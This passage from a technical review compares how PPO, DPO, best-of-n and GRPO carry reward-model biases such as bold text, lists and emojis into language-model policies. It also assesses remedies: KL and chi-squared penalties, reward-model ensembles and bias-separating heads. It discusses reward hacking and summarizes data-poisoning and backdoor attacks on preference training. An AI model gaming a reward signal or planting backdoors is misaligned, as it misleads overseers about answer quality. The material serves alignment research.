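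The comparison does support placing PPO above best-of-16, because both used the same base policy and the same reward model. For bold text, best-of-16 is also limited by how often its samples contain any. If an answer from Llama-3-8B-SFT has a 0.37% chance of containing bold text, best-of-16 can't raise the rate above 5.8% with any reward model. Matching PPO's 22.7% would take at least 70 samples per prompt, and matching iterative DPO at least 85. The limit is much higher for lists, which best-of-16 could in principle put in 99% of answers.

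### Did PPO simply optimize harder?

Both studies used a much larger KL coefficient for DPO than for PPO. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO and an initial value of 0.01 for PPO, and *Alignment Tampering* used 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for PPO. This difference alone might explain why PPO spread more bold text than offline DPO.

The coefficients don't show how large this advantage was. Lamparth and colleagues note that the effect of a KL penalty depends on the scale of the rewards, and DPO's labels don't preserve that scale. Also, neither method seems to have come close to the limit its coefficient sets. At the KL-regularized optimum with $\beta = 0.01$, a bonus of only 0.044 points would multiply the odds of bold text by 79. A reward model that favors bold text in 83% of test pairs probably gives it a much larger bonus.

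The same calculation for offline DPO gives an implicit bonus of 0.25 points. If bold text also won 83% of the mixed pairs in the training data, the DPO loss would be lowest at a bonus of about 1.6 points, assuming that the policy could change only its use of bold text. The learning rate and the number of training steps may therefore have mattered more than the coefficients. DPO's coefficient could still have had some effect, because a pair has less influence on training once any combination of features separates its two answers, and a smaller coefficient delays that drop in influence.

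A comparison at equal reward would be fairer, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the policies' average rewards. They do report length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The base policy scored 10.2%, and the three optimized policies rank in the same order by win rate as by each of the two bias rates. The next table divides the increase in each format by the increase in win rate.

| Method | Win rate after training | Points of bold text per point of win rate | Points of lists per point of win rate |
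|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 21.4% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| PPO | 28.8% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 33.1% | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Per point of win rate, the online methods still transmit more bias toward bold text, but offline DPO transmits the most bias toward lists. Stronger optimization could therefore explain the ranking for lists but not for bold text. However, win rate is an imperfect measure because the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, has the same biases. In the researchers' tests, it preferred bold text in 89.5% of matched pairs and lists in 75.8%, counting ties as half a win, so some of the improvement in win rate may simply reflect the formatting.

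On Xu and colleagues' safety task, DPO trained on new answers labeled by a reward model also earned a much lower helpfulness reward than PPO. If DPO often falls short in this way, it will pass on less of the reward model's bias in typical use, but also less of what the reward model gets right.

### Fresh answers and the moving reference

Offline and iterative DPO are easier to compare because they used the same KL coefficient, learning rate and number of reward-model queries. If each iterative round made two passes over its pairs, as offline DPO did, both also took about 940 gradient steps.

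After its first round, with 20,000 pairs, iterative DPO had increased formatting about as much as offline DPO did with 60,000, and their win rates were similar (20.7% and 21.4%). Tripling the number of pairs from the same starting policy therefore made little difference. The additional bias came from the second and third rounds, in which the updated policy both wrote the answers and served as the reference.

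Fresh answers matter most for rare features. When 0.37% of answers contain bold text, at most 1.8% of prompts have it in any of their five answers. When 4.2% of answers contain it, up to 19% of prompts do, so the policy can learn to use it from about ten times as many pairs. Lists could already appear among the five answers to as many as 79% of prompts, and a rise to 44.8% of answers increases this only to 95%. This could explain why the online methods had a much larger advantage over offline DPO for bold text than for lists.

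Resetting the reference policy also loosens the KL constraint, so three perfectly optimized rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would reach the optimum for $\beta \approx 0.033$. In actual training, the effect compounded less. The rate of bold text reached 26.9%, but it would have reached 86% if every round had multiplied the odds of bold text by 12, as offline DPO did.

PPO usually keeps its original reference model. If it did here, a large increase in bold text doesn't require resetting the reference. But iterative DPO increased lists more than offline DPO did, while PPO hardly did, so the reset may explain part of the difference between iterative DPO and PPO.

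Kim and colleagues separated the two changes by updating DPO's reference policy between rounds while still training on the original dataset. The resulting policies had lower win rates on new kinds of prompts than policies trained with improved data in each round, so the new data helped beyond the effect of updating the reference policy. Kim and colleagues didn't measure bias rates, though, and the same experiment with a planted bias would be more informative.

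### Whether the source of DPO's labels matters

In *Alignment Tampering*, DPO used GPT-4.1's rankings of answers directly, while PPO and best-of-n used a reward model trained on those rankings. The DPO result therefore does not strictly show a reward model passing on its biases.

In this case, the difference probably mattered little. Among the answers sampled for best-of-n, the reward model gave those with "AI" an average score of 6.57 and the others −1.91, a gap of more than two standard deviations. If it had labeled DPO's pairs, it would usually have chosen answers with the word, as GPT-4.1 did. The two training signals were also similarly biased. On pairs with similar content, the reward model favored the word 76.9% of the time and DPO's implicit reward 74.4%.

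DPO's rise to 100% isn't surprising, because when only one answer in a pair contained the word, that answer was chosen more than 99% of the time. A policy that could change only its use of the word would need an implicit bonus of about 5.8 points to match these labels, and at $\beta=0.1$ even a small fraction of that bonus would make the word appear in nearly every answer. A weaker bias, or measurements from early in training, would show more about how DPO and PPO differ.

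### The missing method

Neither study tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but their data allow a rough prediction. In *Alignment Tampering*, about 44% of the chosen answers contained "AI", so a policy that imitated them perfectly would use the word about as often. DPO reached 100% with the same chosen answers because it also learned from the rejected ones, only 3% of which contained the word.

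For Llama-3-8B-SFT, at most 1.8% of best-of-five answers can contain bold text if the training prompts resemble the test prompts. One round of perfect imitation would therefore lead to less than half as much bold text as offline DPO did. Three such rounds would be equivalent to best-of-125, whose ceiling is 37%, so repeated rounds could in principle lead to more bold text than PPO. Real training would probably fall well short of this ceiling, as the reward did in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

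### Evidence from poisoned data

Research on data poisoning also compares DPO with methods that use a reward model, examining how many false comparisons an attacker needs to steer a policy toward a target behavior.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound on how much more data it takes to attack DPO than to attack a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. The proof assumes simple policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. DPO becomes less susceptible relative to the other method as the attacker's target policy gets further from the reference policy. This fits the results for bold text, where bold was very rare at the start and DPO lagged far behind PPO.

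In contrast, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) concludes that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO to backdoor attacks, which plant a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Changing 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor with DPO. However, the attack used DPO's own scores to select the most influential pairs, and the paper leaves finding a similarly efficient attack on PPO to future work. Attacks without a trigger needed 25% of the data. This figure is probably more relevant to reward-model biases, since most of them have no trigger either.

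In both papers, the attacker corrupts the comparisons themselves. A biased reward model can affect every label in DPO's dataset, so neither the theorem nor the experiments directly predict how the methods rank when they share a reward model.

### Other reward models and newer comparisons

Zhang and colleagues also measured two public models that other developers had trained from Llama-3-8B-SFT with the same code and settings. The reward models were different: they had learned from more preference data and had no deliberately planted bias. The iterative DPO model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%, while the PPO model used bold text in only 7.9% but lists in 57.4%. In the main experiment, PPO had used both less often than iterative DPO, by about 9 percentage points for lists and 4 for bold text. Changing the reward model can therefore affect formatting more than switching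 between these two methods.

The base policy also matters when the method stays the same. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Gemma 2 with DPO on labels from each of three reward models. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3's answers became 11% to 20% longer, and Gemma 2's became 18% to 28% longer. Gemma 2's answers grew by a larger percentage with all three reward models. Each policy learned from its own samples, so the labeled pairs may have differed as well.

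A newer comparison, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, covers best-of-n and GRPO, the on-policy method that scores answers relative to a group. Both used the same reward model, built on Mistral-7B, and the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. The purpose was to test a correction to the reward model, however, and the researchers did not match the strength of the two methods. The GRPO results before correction are still useful as a test of transmission:

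| Policy | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, after GRPO | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after GRPO | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |

Qwen's answers became 21% longer and much more verbose, with almost no gain in quality. Llama's answers improved more and grew only 6% longer, but their sycophancy score nearly doubled. The two policies thus picked up different biases from the same reward model and algorithm. The sycophancy scores are low, so small differences between them may not be reliable.

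*BiasGRPO* (2026) tests a variant of DPO for reducing social bias and describes DPO as less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because its dataset is fixed. This agrees with the results for bold text. But *BiasGRPO* aims to remove prejudice that the policy already has, so a method that changes the policy less could leave more of that prejudice in place.

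## What KL penalties prevent and what they let through

PPO, DPO, best-of-n sampling and rejection-sampling fine-tuning each have a setting that limits how far the policy can move from the base policy. Developers rely on this limit to keep the policy near answers that the reward model scores reliably. The limit is effective at preventing garbled text but much less effective at preventing a habit such as using lists.

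### Where each method sets its limit

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while the original version of GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), adds it to the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that implementations vary. In both places, each nat of KL divergence cancels $\beta$ points of reward, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, so training still favors moving away from the reference model when the reward bonus is large enough.

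In DPO, $\beta$ sits inside the loss and restrains the policy only through the answers in the dataset.

Best-of-n sampling caps the KL divergence at $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ instead of penalizing it. The cap holds however much reward a larger divergence would earn. If rejection-sampling fine-tuning imitates the best-of-$k$ distribution perfectly, each extra round raises the cap by roughly $\ln k$ nats.

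### The least KL divergence that makes a habit universal

Suppose a feature appears in a share $p$ of the base policy's answers and a share $q$ of the optimized policy's. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total into a part for the change in the feature's frequency and a part for changes among answers of each kind:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,D_1 + (1-q)\,D_0.$$

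Here $D_1$ is the divergence among answers with the feature and $D_0$ the divergence among answers without it. Neither can be negative. If every answer has the feature, $q=1$ and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \ln\frac{1}{p} + D_1 \;\ge\; \ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

The policy reaches this minimum if it drops all answers without the feature and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.

The table gives the minimum for several base rates. The last two columns show the bonus the reward model must give the feature for it to appear in 90% of answers at the KL-regularized optimum, assuming the rest of the reward is independent of the feature.

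| Base rate | Least KL divergence to make it universal (nats) | Bonus needed at $\beta=0.04$ | Bonus needed at $\beta=0.12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| One in $10^{100}$ | 230 | 9.3 | 27.9 |

A bonus of 0.27 points corresponds to winning 57% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. At $\beta=0.04$, that slight preference can spread a habit from 1% of answers to 90%. The penalty gives strong protection only in the last row. Garbled text can be that improbable under a base policy, because the probabilities of its unlikely tokens multiply. PPO will rarely sample a one-in-a-million habit and so can rarely reward it, which matters more than the penalty does.

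A KL penalty protects against very strange text but does little to prevent habits the base policy already has. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image-generating models, makes the same point with two outputs that are equally probable under the reference policy, so their relative probability after training depends only on the proxy reward. At $\beta=0.04$, a reward difference of 0.1 points makes the higher-scoring output 12 times as probable as the other. Conversely, *SAGE* (2026) argues that the penalty keeps rare lines of reasoning rare even when they earn full reward. At the exact optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the base policy.

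The penalty also does little to stop the policy from abandoning kinds of answers the base policy gave, because it averages over the optimized policy's answers. Raising the share of answers with bullets from 20% to 99.9% produces a divergence of 1.6 nats. Averaged over the base policy's answers instead, the divergence is 5.0 nats, because plain prose has almost disappeared. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both divergences during reinforcement learning. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the one used in the penalty, but the other fell much more slowly, and the policy could still discard useful ways of reasoning.

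The $\ln(1/p)$ figure is a lower bound, and a policy with that much KL divergence need not have a universal habit. Under PPO, the divergence may instead come from better content or from drift that the reward model ignores. The minimum is higher when base rates vary across prompts. If a habit appears in 39% of answers to half the prompts and 1% of answers to the other half, making it universal takes at least 2.8 nats, not the 1.6 nats calculated from the 20% average. The bound is most useful for ruling out large increases. For example, a policy 3 nats from its base can't have raised a habit from 1% to more than about 77% of answers.

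Raising $\beta$ reduces transmission, but it also reduces the improvement in quality. In the emoji example, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 1 cuts the increase in emojis from 76 points to 13 and the gain in quality from four standard deviations to one. The increase in emojis per standard deviation of quality gained falls only from 19 points to 13.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several KL penalty coefficients, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same whatever the coefficient. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping an unpenalized run early. In the idealized PPO update, too, stopping earlier has the same effect as a larger $\beta$.

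The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two widened, and Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments. Some of the extra proxy reward could have come from biased features. If so, a penalized policy would show more bias than an early-stopped one at the same KL divergence, but the experiment did not measure those features.

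Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how much each update changes the policy, which slows the growth of KL divergence from the base policy. In their runs, this indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

A newer experiment found that a KL penalty helped even with early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models against learned reward models and used early stopping in every run. The penalty raised the win rate against reference answers from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. However, they tuned the penalty's coefficient for each model size,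 which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried gradient regularization, which penalizes the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The idea is that a policy exploiting an error often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in the weights loses much of the reward. This raised the three win rates further, to 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. But they acknowledge that the method can favor flat errors. A steady bonus for every answer with a list may be such an error.

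### When reward errors have heavy tails

How well a KL penalty works also depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if, as $t$ grows, the probability of values above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a>0$. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, those policies are no better than the base policy.

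The construction makes extreme answers slightly more common. Suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in $10^{12}$ answers. A policy that gives such answers one time in 1,000 raises the average reward by about 15 points, yet its KL divergence is only

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\ln 0.999 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

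Setting the threshold to one million and the frequency to one in 100,000 gives the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. This doesn't work with a normal distribution, because the probability of extreme values falls too fast.

The proof does not assume that error and quality are independent, but the reassuring result for light tails does. If error and quality are independent and light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the proxy reward is continuous, then the quality of the KL-regularized optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for keeping only answers above a high reward threshold, which resembles best-of-n sampling with large $n$.

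The emoji example meets all the conditions of the reassuring theorem. As $\beta$ approaches zero, quality rises without limit and the emoji rate approaches 100%. The theorem guarantees good answers on average but doesn't limit how often a bias appears. In the catastrophic case, by contrast, the exploit may appear in so few answers that the bias rate barely changes.

Independence between error and quality matters even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. Answers within one standard deviation of the average have a normally distributed scoring error with variance 4, and all other answers are scored exactly. The very highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for those scores brings average quality back to where it started.

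The researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the base policy that using it in 1% of answers would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Keeping only the top-scoring one in 600,000 ordinary answers takes about the same KL divergence and raises the average reward far more.

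The search therefore found no sign of catastrophic errors in these reward models, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible text. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. The theorem shows only that catastrophic policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed KL coefficient is more likely to produce other policies. They attribute the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed to dependence between the reward model's error and the text's true quality.

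### Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence

A penalty that grows faster for improbable answers would rule out the catastrophic policies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so an answer that becomes a million times as probable counts as only 13.8 in the average. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. For the policy that gives extreme answers one time in 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about one million.

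Laidlaw and colleagues assume that proxy and gold rewards have a positive correlation $\kappa$ across the base policy's answers. Let $P$ and $G$ be the policy's gains in proxy and gold reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. They prove that

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(P - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\Big).$$

The standardized proxy reward equals $\kappa$ times the standardized gold reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with variance $1-\kappa^2$. The square root is the most that a policy at this distance can gain from the remainder, so any further gain in proxy reward must come from gold reward.

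This result requires finite variances and a policy that gives only answers the base policy could give, but it does not require light tails or independence. Using it also requires an estimate of $\kappa$, and therefore some gold scores. It does not guarantee an improvement, since the right-hand side may never rise above zero.

The bound is a reason to subtract $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, where $\lambda$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. In the emoji example, $\lambda$ is 0.3. Adding an emoji to every answer, with no other change, raises the average reward by 0.9 points. The square root of the chi-squared divergence is $\sqrt{1/0.1-1}=3$, so the penalty is also 0.9 and the policy gains nothing. But once the policy also moves toward better answers, the square root makes a few more emojis add less to the penalty than to the reward, so the optimum would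 still have more emojis than the base policy.

In the language-model experiment, a large reward model supplied the gold reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The base policy had a median gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, training reached 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between their results is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

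*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested both penalties in standard reinforcement-learning tasks. When the best policy was far from the reference, often no coefficient stopped reward hacking without also blocking real improvement.

### Tests on strange text, length and confidence

KL penalties most clearly succeed at preventing strange text. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems, with a small language model as the judge. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. The unpenalized models had learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty helped a smaller policy much less, which reached 24.2% accuracy with the penalty and 20.7% without it.

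*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement-learning failures, attributes repetitive or nonsensical text partly to a weak KL penalty and recommends a coefficient of at least 0.005. For answers that stay correct but keep getting longer, it recommends changing how the loss averages over tokens and capping their length.

The effect on length varies. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient in their PPO runs and measured the average answer in tokens:

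| Task | Before PPO | PPO, $\beta=0.04$ | PPO, $\beta=0.12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 |

The stronger KL penalty removed most of the extra length on WebGPT and almost none on the other two tasks. It lowered the reward on all three, and the resulting policies won only 43% to 45% of comparisons with standard PPO. With even larger coefficients, training did not converge.

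The penalty had a larger effect when the reward depended only on length. On RLCD, removing it lengthened answers from 98 to 163 tokens and cut the win rate against the starting model from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive padding incurs a large penalty, so the policy has to fill the extra space with description.

For math training with GRPO, *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports answers averaging 763 tokens with the KL penalty and 779 without it. Removing the penalty made answers 11% longer under one variant of the method and 7% shorter under another.

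A policy can also become overconfident despite a KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.02 in the GRPO runs where a length penalty made answers shorter, overconfident and less accurate. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Confident phrasing is probably common in the base policy's answers, so using it more would add little KL divergence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't vary the KL coefficient, and a larger one might have reduced the shift.

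A KL penalty can stop a specific behavior if the reference policy rarely shows it. This may be why the penalty toward a reference persona in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* nearly eliminated reward hacking.

### Training without the penalty

Many developers now omit the penalty when a program can check the answers. The usual reason, given in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), is that there is no learned reward model whose scores become unreliable far from the base policy. A survey of reasoning models, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists six projects that dropped the penalty, including DAPO and Xiaomi's MiMo, and two that kept it with good results. One of the six, Open-Reasoner-Zero, found that the penalty considerably limited how much longer answers grew.

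The penalty can also stall learning. In an experiment for the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a coefficient of 0.001 pulled the policy back toward the reference model in the second stage of training, and the policy's score on a math competition stopped improving. The released Skywork models used no penalty. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a coefficient of 0.04 delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed the penalty and reports no overoptimization, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by subject, with little or none for math.

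These results don't carry over to training against a learned reward model or a judge. Ackermann and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model did about equally well with and without the KL penalty (72.4% and 72.9%) when a program checked its answers. When they trained it with a judge instead, it failed almost completely without the penalty.

A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this to let the policy keep improving, but still credits the penalty with limiting overfitting to spurious rewards. On a summarization task, Ackermann and colleagues found that these resets raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, more than any fixed penalty coefficient achieved, though another model gained nothing.

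Each reset also makes the habits acquired so far part of the reference. If a habit has grown from 1% to 30% of answers, extending it to every answer requires a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats from the original base policy, but as little as 1.2 nats from the new reference.

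## Reward-model ensembles and corrections to the reward

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can follow a reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct them. Other remedies change the reward itself. Some combine several reward models, in the hope that their mistakes differ, and others remove a known bias from the score.

### Combining several scores

An ensemble consists of $k$ reward models, $r_1,\dots,r_k$, whose scores the developer merges into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of merging them:

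$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{unc}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(r_i - r_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

The worst-case score is the lowest in the ensemble. The uncertainty-weighted score subtracts a multiple of the variance, so an answer loses reward when the models disagree about it.

Suppose three reward models each overrate one feature by 2.4 points. Model A overrates jargon, model B flattery and model C exclamation marks. All three also add one point for an emoji. The table shows how they score five answers to the same prompt, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

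| Answer | True quality | A | B | C | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| With jargon | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| With flattery | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| With exclamation marks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| With an emoji | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

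Used alone, each model would give its highest score to one of the three worst answers. All three ensembles rank the plain answer above those, because two of the three models score each of those answers correctly. But all three ensembles rank the answer with the emoji first. The models all give it the same inflated score, so its lowest score is also inflated and the variance is zero.

Taking the mean protects least, because it only divides a single model's error by three. If model A overrated jargon by more than 3 points, the jargon answer would have a higher mean score than the plain answer, but not a higher worst-case score.

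An ensemble can pass on more of a shared bias than a single reward model does. In the earlier emoji example, 10% of answers have an emoji and earn a one-point bonus. Suppose each reward model's scores also contain random noise with variance 1. With one model, best-of-2 raises the emoji rate by 3.4 percentage points. Averaging five models with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a fifth, and best-of-2 then raises the rate by 4.3 percentage points. With less noise, the bonus decides more of the comparisons, but so does true quality, so the answers also improve. At the KL-regularized optimum, the emoji rate would be the same with one model or five, because noise that is independent of emojis cancels out of the odds of an emoji.

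Merging scores also requires a common scale, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide. If model A scored every answer ten points higher than the other models did, the worst-case rule would never use its scores. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt would remove this offset.

### Ensembles under best-of-n and PPO

Coste and colleagues repeated the overoptimization experiments of Gao and colleagues with open models. Their main ensemble had five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters each, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. All five proxies learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random seed, which set the data order and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

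Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither the worst-case nor the uncertainty-weighted ensemble overoptimized, but the mean ensemble did when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average result for a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent under PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles only reduced it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to the ensembles prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its policy ended with a much lower gold reward. Ensembles therefore helped under both optimizers, and they still helped when the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the policy.

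These results concern lost quality, and all five proxies came from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining run, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. This fits the later finding by Christian and colleagues that reward models inherit biases from the language model they start from, since members with the same starting point will share those biases.

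Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs still did not eliminate reward hacking, because every member shared some errors. For example, policies trained to be helpful still shifted toward writing lists. If the preference for lists comes from the raters, adding members trained on the same data cannot remove it.

### When every reward model learns the same bias

WARM, short for weight-averaged reward models, is a cheaper kind of ensemble. The developer trains several reward models from the same starting point with different settings, then averages their weights into one network. Running it costs no more than running a single reward model. If the trained weights $\theta_i$ are close to their average $\bar\theta$, each model's score is approximately

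$$r(\theta_i) \approx r(\bar\theta) + \nabla r(\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_i - \bar\theta).$$

The differences $\theta_i - \bar\theta$ sum to zero, so the average of these scores is approximately $r(\bar\theta)$. WARM therefore behaves much like a mean ensemble and should keep any bias its members share.

*Alignment Tampering* tested WARM on the policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", along with two methods meant to make a single reward model ignore irrelevant features. InfoRM passes the model's internal representation of an answer through an information bottleneck, which should keep only what helps predict the preferred answer. RRM adds constructed pairs to the training data to help the model distinguish features that respond to the prompt from irrelevant ones.

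The results looked very different under PPO. The policy started with a bias rate of 19% and, by definition, a win rate of 50% against itself.

| Reward model | Highest bias rate | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

InfoRM and RRM transmitted less bias, but they also improved the answers much less. For each point of win rate gained, the bias rate rose by about 2.8 points with InfoRM, 2.4 with RRM and at most 2.0 with WARM. This comparison makes WARM look slightly better than it is because its bias rate could not rise past 100%. Still, InfoRM and RRM seem to have slowed optimization overall instead of separating bias from quality.

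Under best-of-n, the bias and win rates rose almost identically with all three reward models, so the lower bias rates of InfoRM and RRM did not carry over to this second optimizer. One possible explanation is that these methods shrink the gaps between scores without changing the ranking much, which would weaken PPO with a KL penalty but leave best-of-n's choices mostly the same.

The test was hard because a bottleneck is meant to keep information that helps predict the preferred answer, and the word "AI" does help predict it. When only one answer in a training pair contained "AI", that answer was almost always the chosen one.

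Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the reward model's representation into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part and compute the reward from the causal part alone. A second scoring layer is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that layer fail. In math and dialogue experiments, the reward model was less sensitive to length and sycophancy, and policies trained against it with PPO, the only policy-training method they used, did better than those trained against the baselines.

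The training objective pushes anything that predicts the label out of the non-causal part, whether or not it causes the label. A word that nearly always appears in the winning answer would therefore tend to end up in the causal part. If the labels don't distinguish a bias from quality, the developer needs other information, such as new comparisons or a description of the bias.

*Alignment Tampering* also tested collecting new comparisons after each round of PPO. The researchers took the best policy so far, sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They added the resulting pairs to the earlier data, trained a new reward model and restarted PPO from the initial policy. The bias rate rose about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It rose more slowly in the fourth round and much less in the fifth.

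The researchers attribute this to the new pairs. The best policies used "AI" in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had the word in both answers and didn't train the reward model to favor it. If every new pair had the word in both answers, the share of pairs with it only in the chosen answer would have fallen from 41% to about 14% by the fifth round. This dilution may not fully explain the result, since in another of their experiments, best-of-n increased the word's use even when biased pairs made up only 5% of otherwise ordinary data. The fifth round's win rate also rose more slowly. The researchers ran these rounds only with PPO.

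### A separate head for formatting

If a developer can name a bias and count it, the reward model can learn it separately. Zhang and colleagues did this for bold text and lists, adapting an earlier method for length. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads. One gives a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a format score $r_F$. Training fits the sum of the two to the comparisons and adds the term

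$$\lambda_C\big(\,|\rho(r_Q, c)| - \rho(r_F, c)\,\big),$$

where $c$ counts the bold words or list items in an answer, $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch, and $\lambda_C$ sets the strength. This pushes the correlation between quality score and formatting toward zero and makes the format head absorb the preference for it. In this design, the developer drops the format head after training and uses the quality score as the reward.

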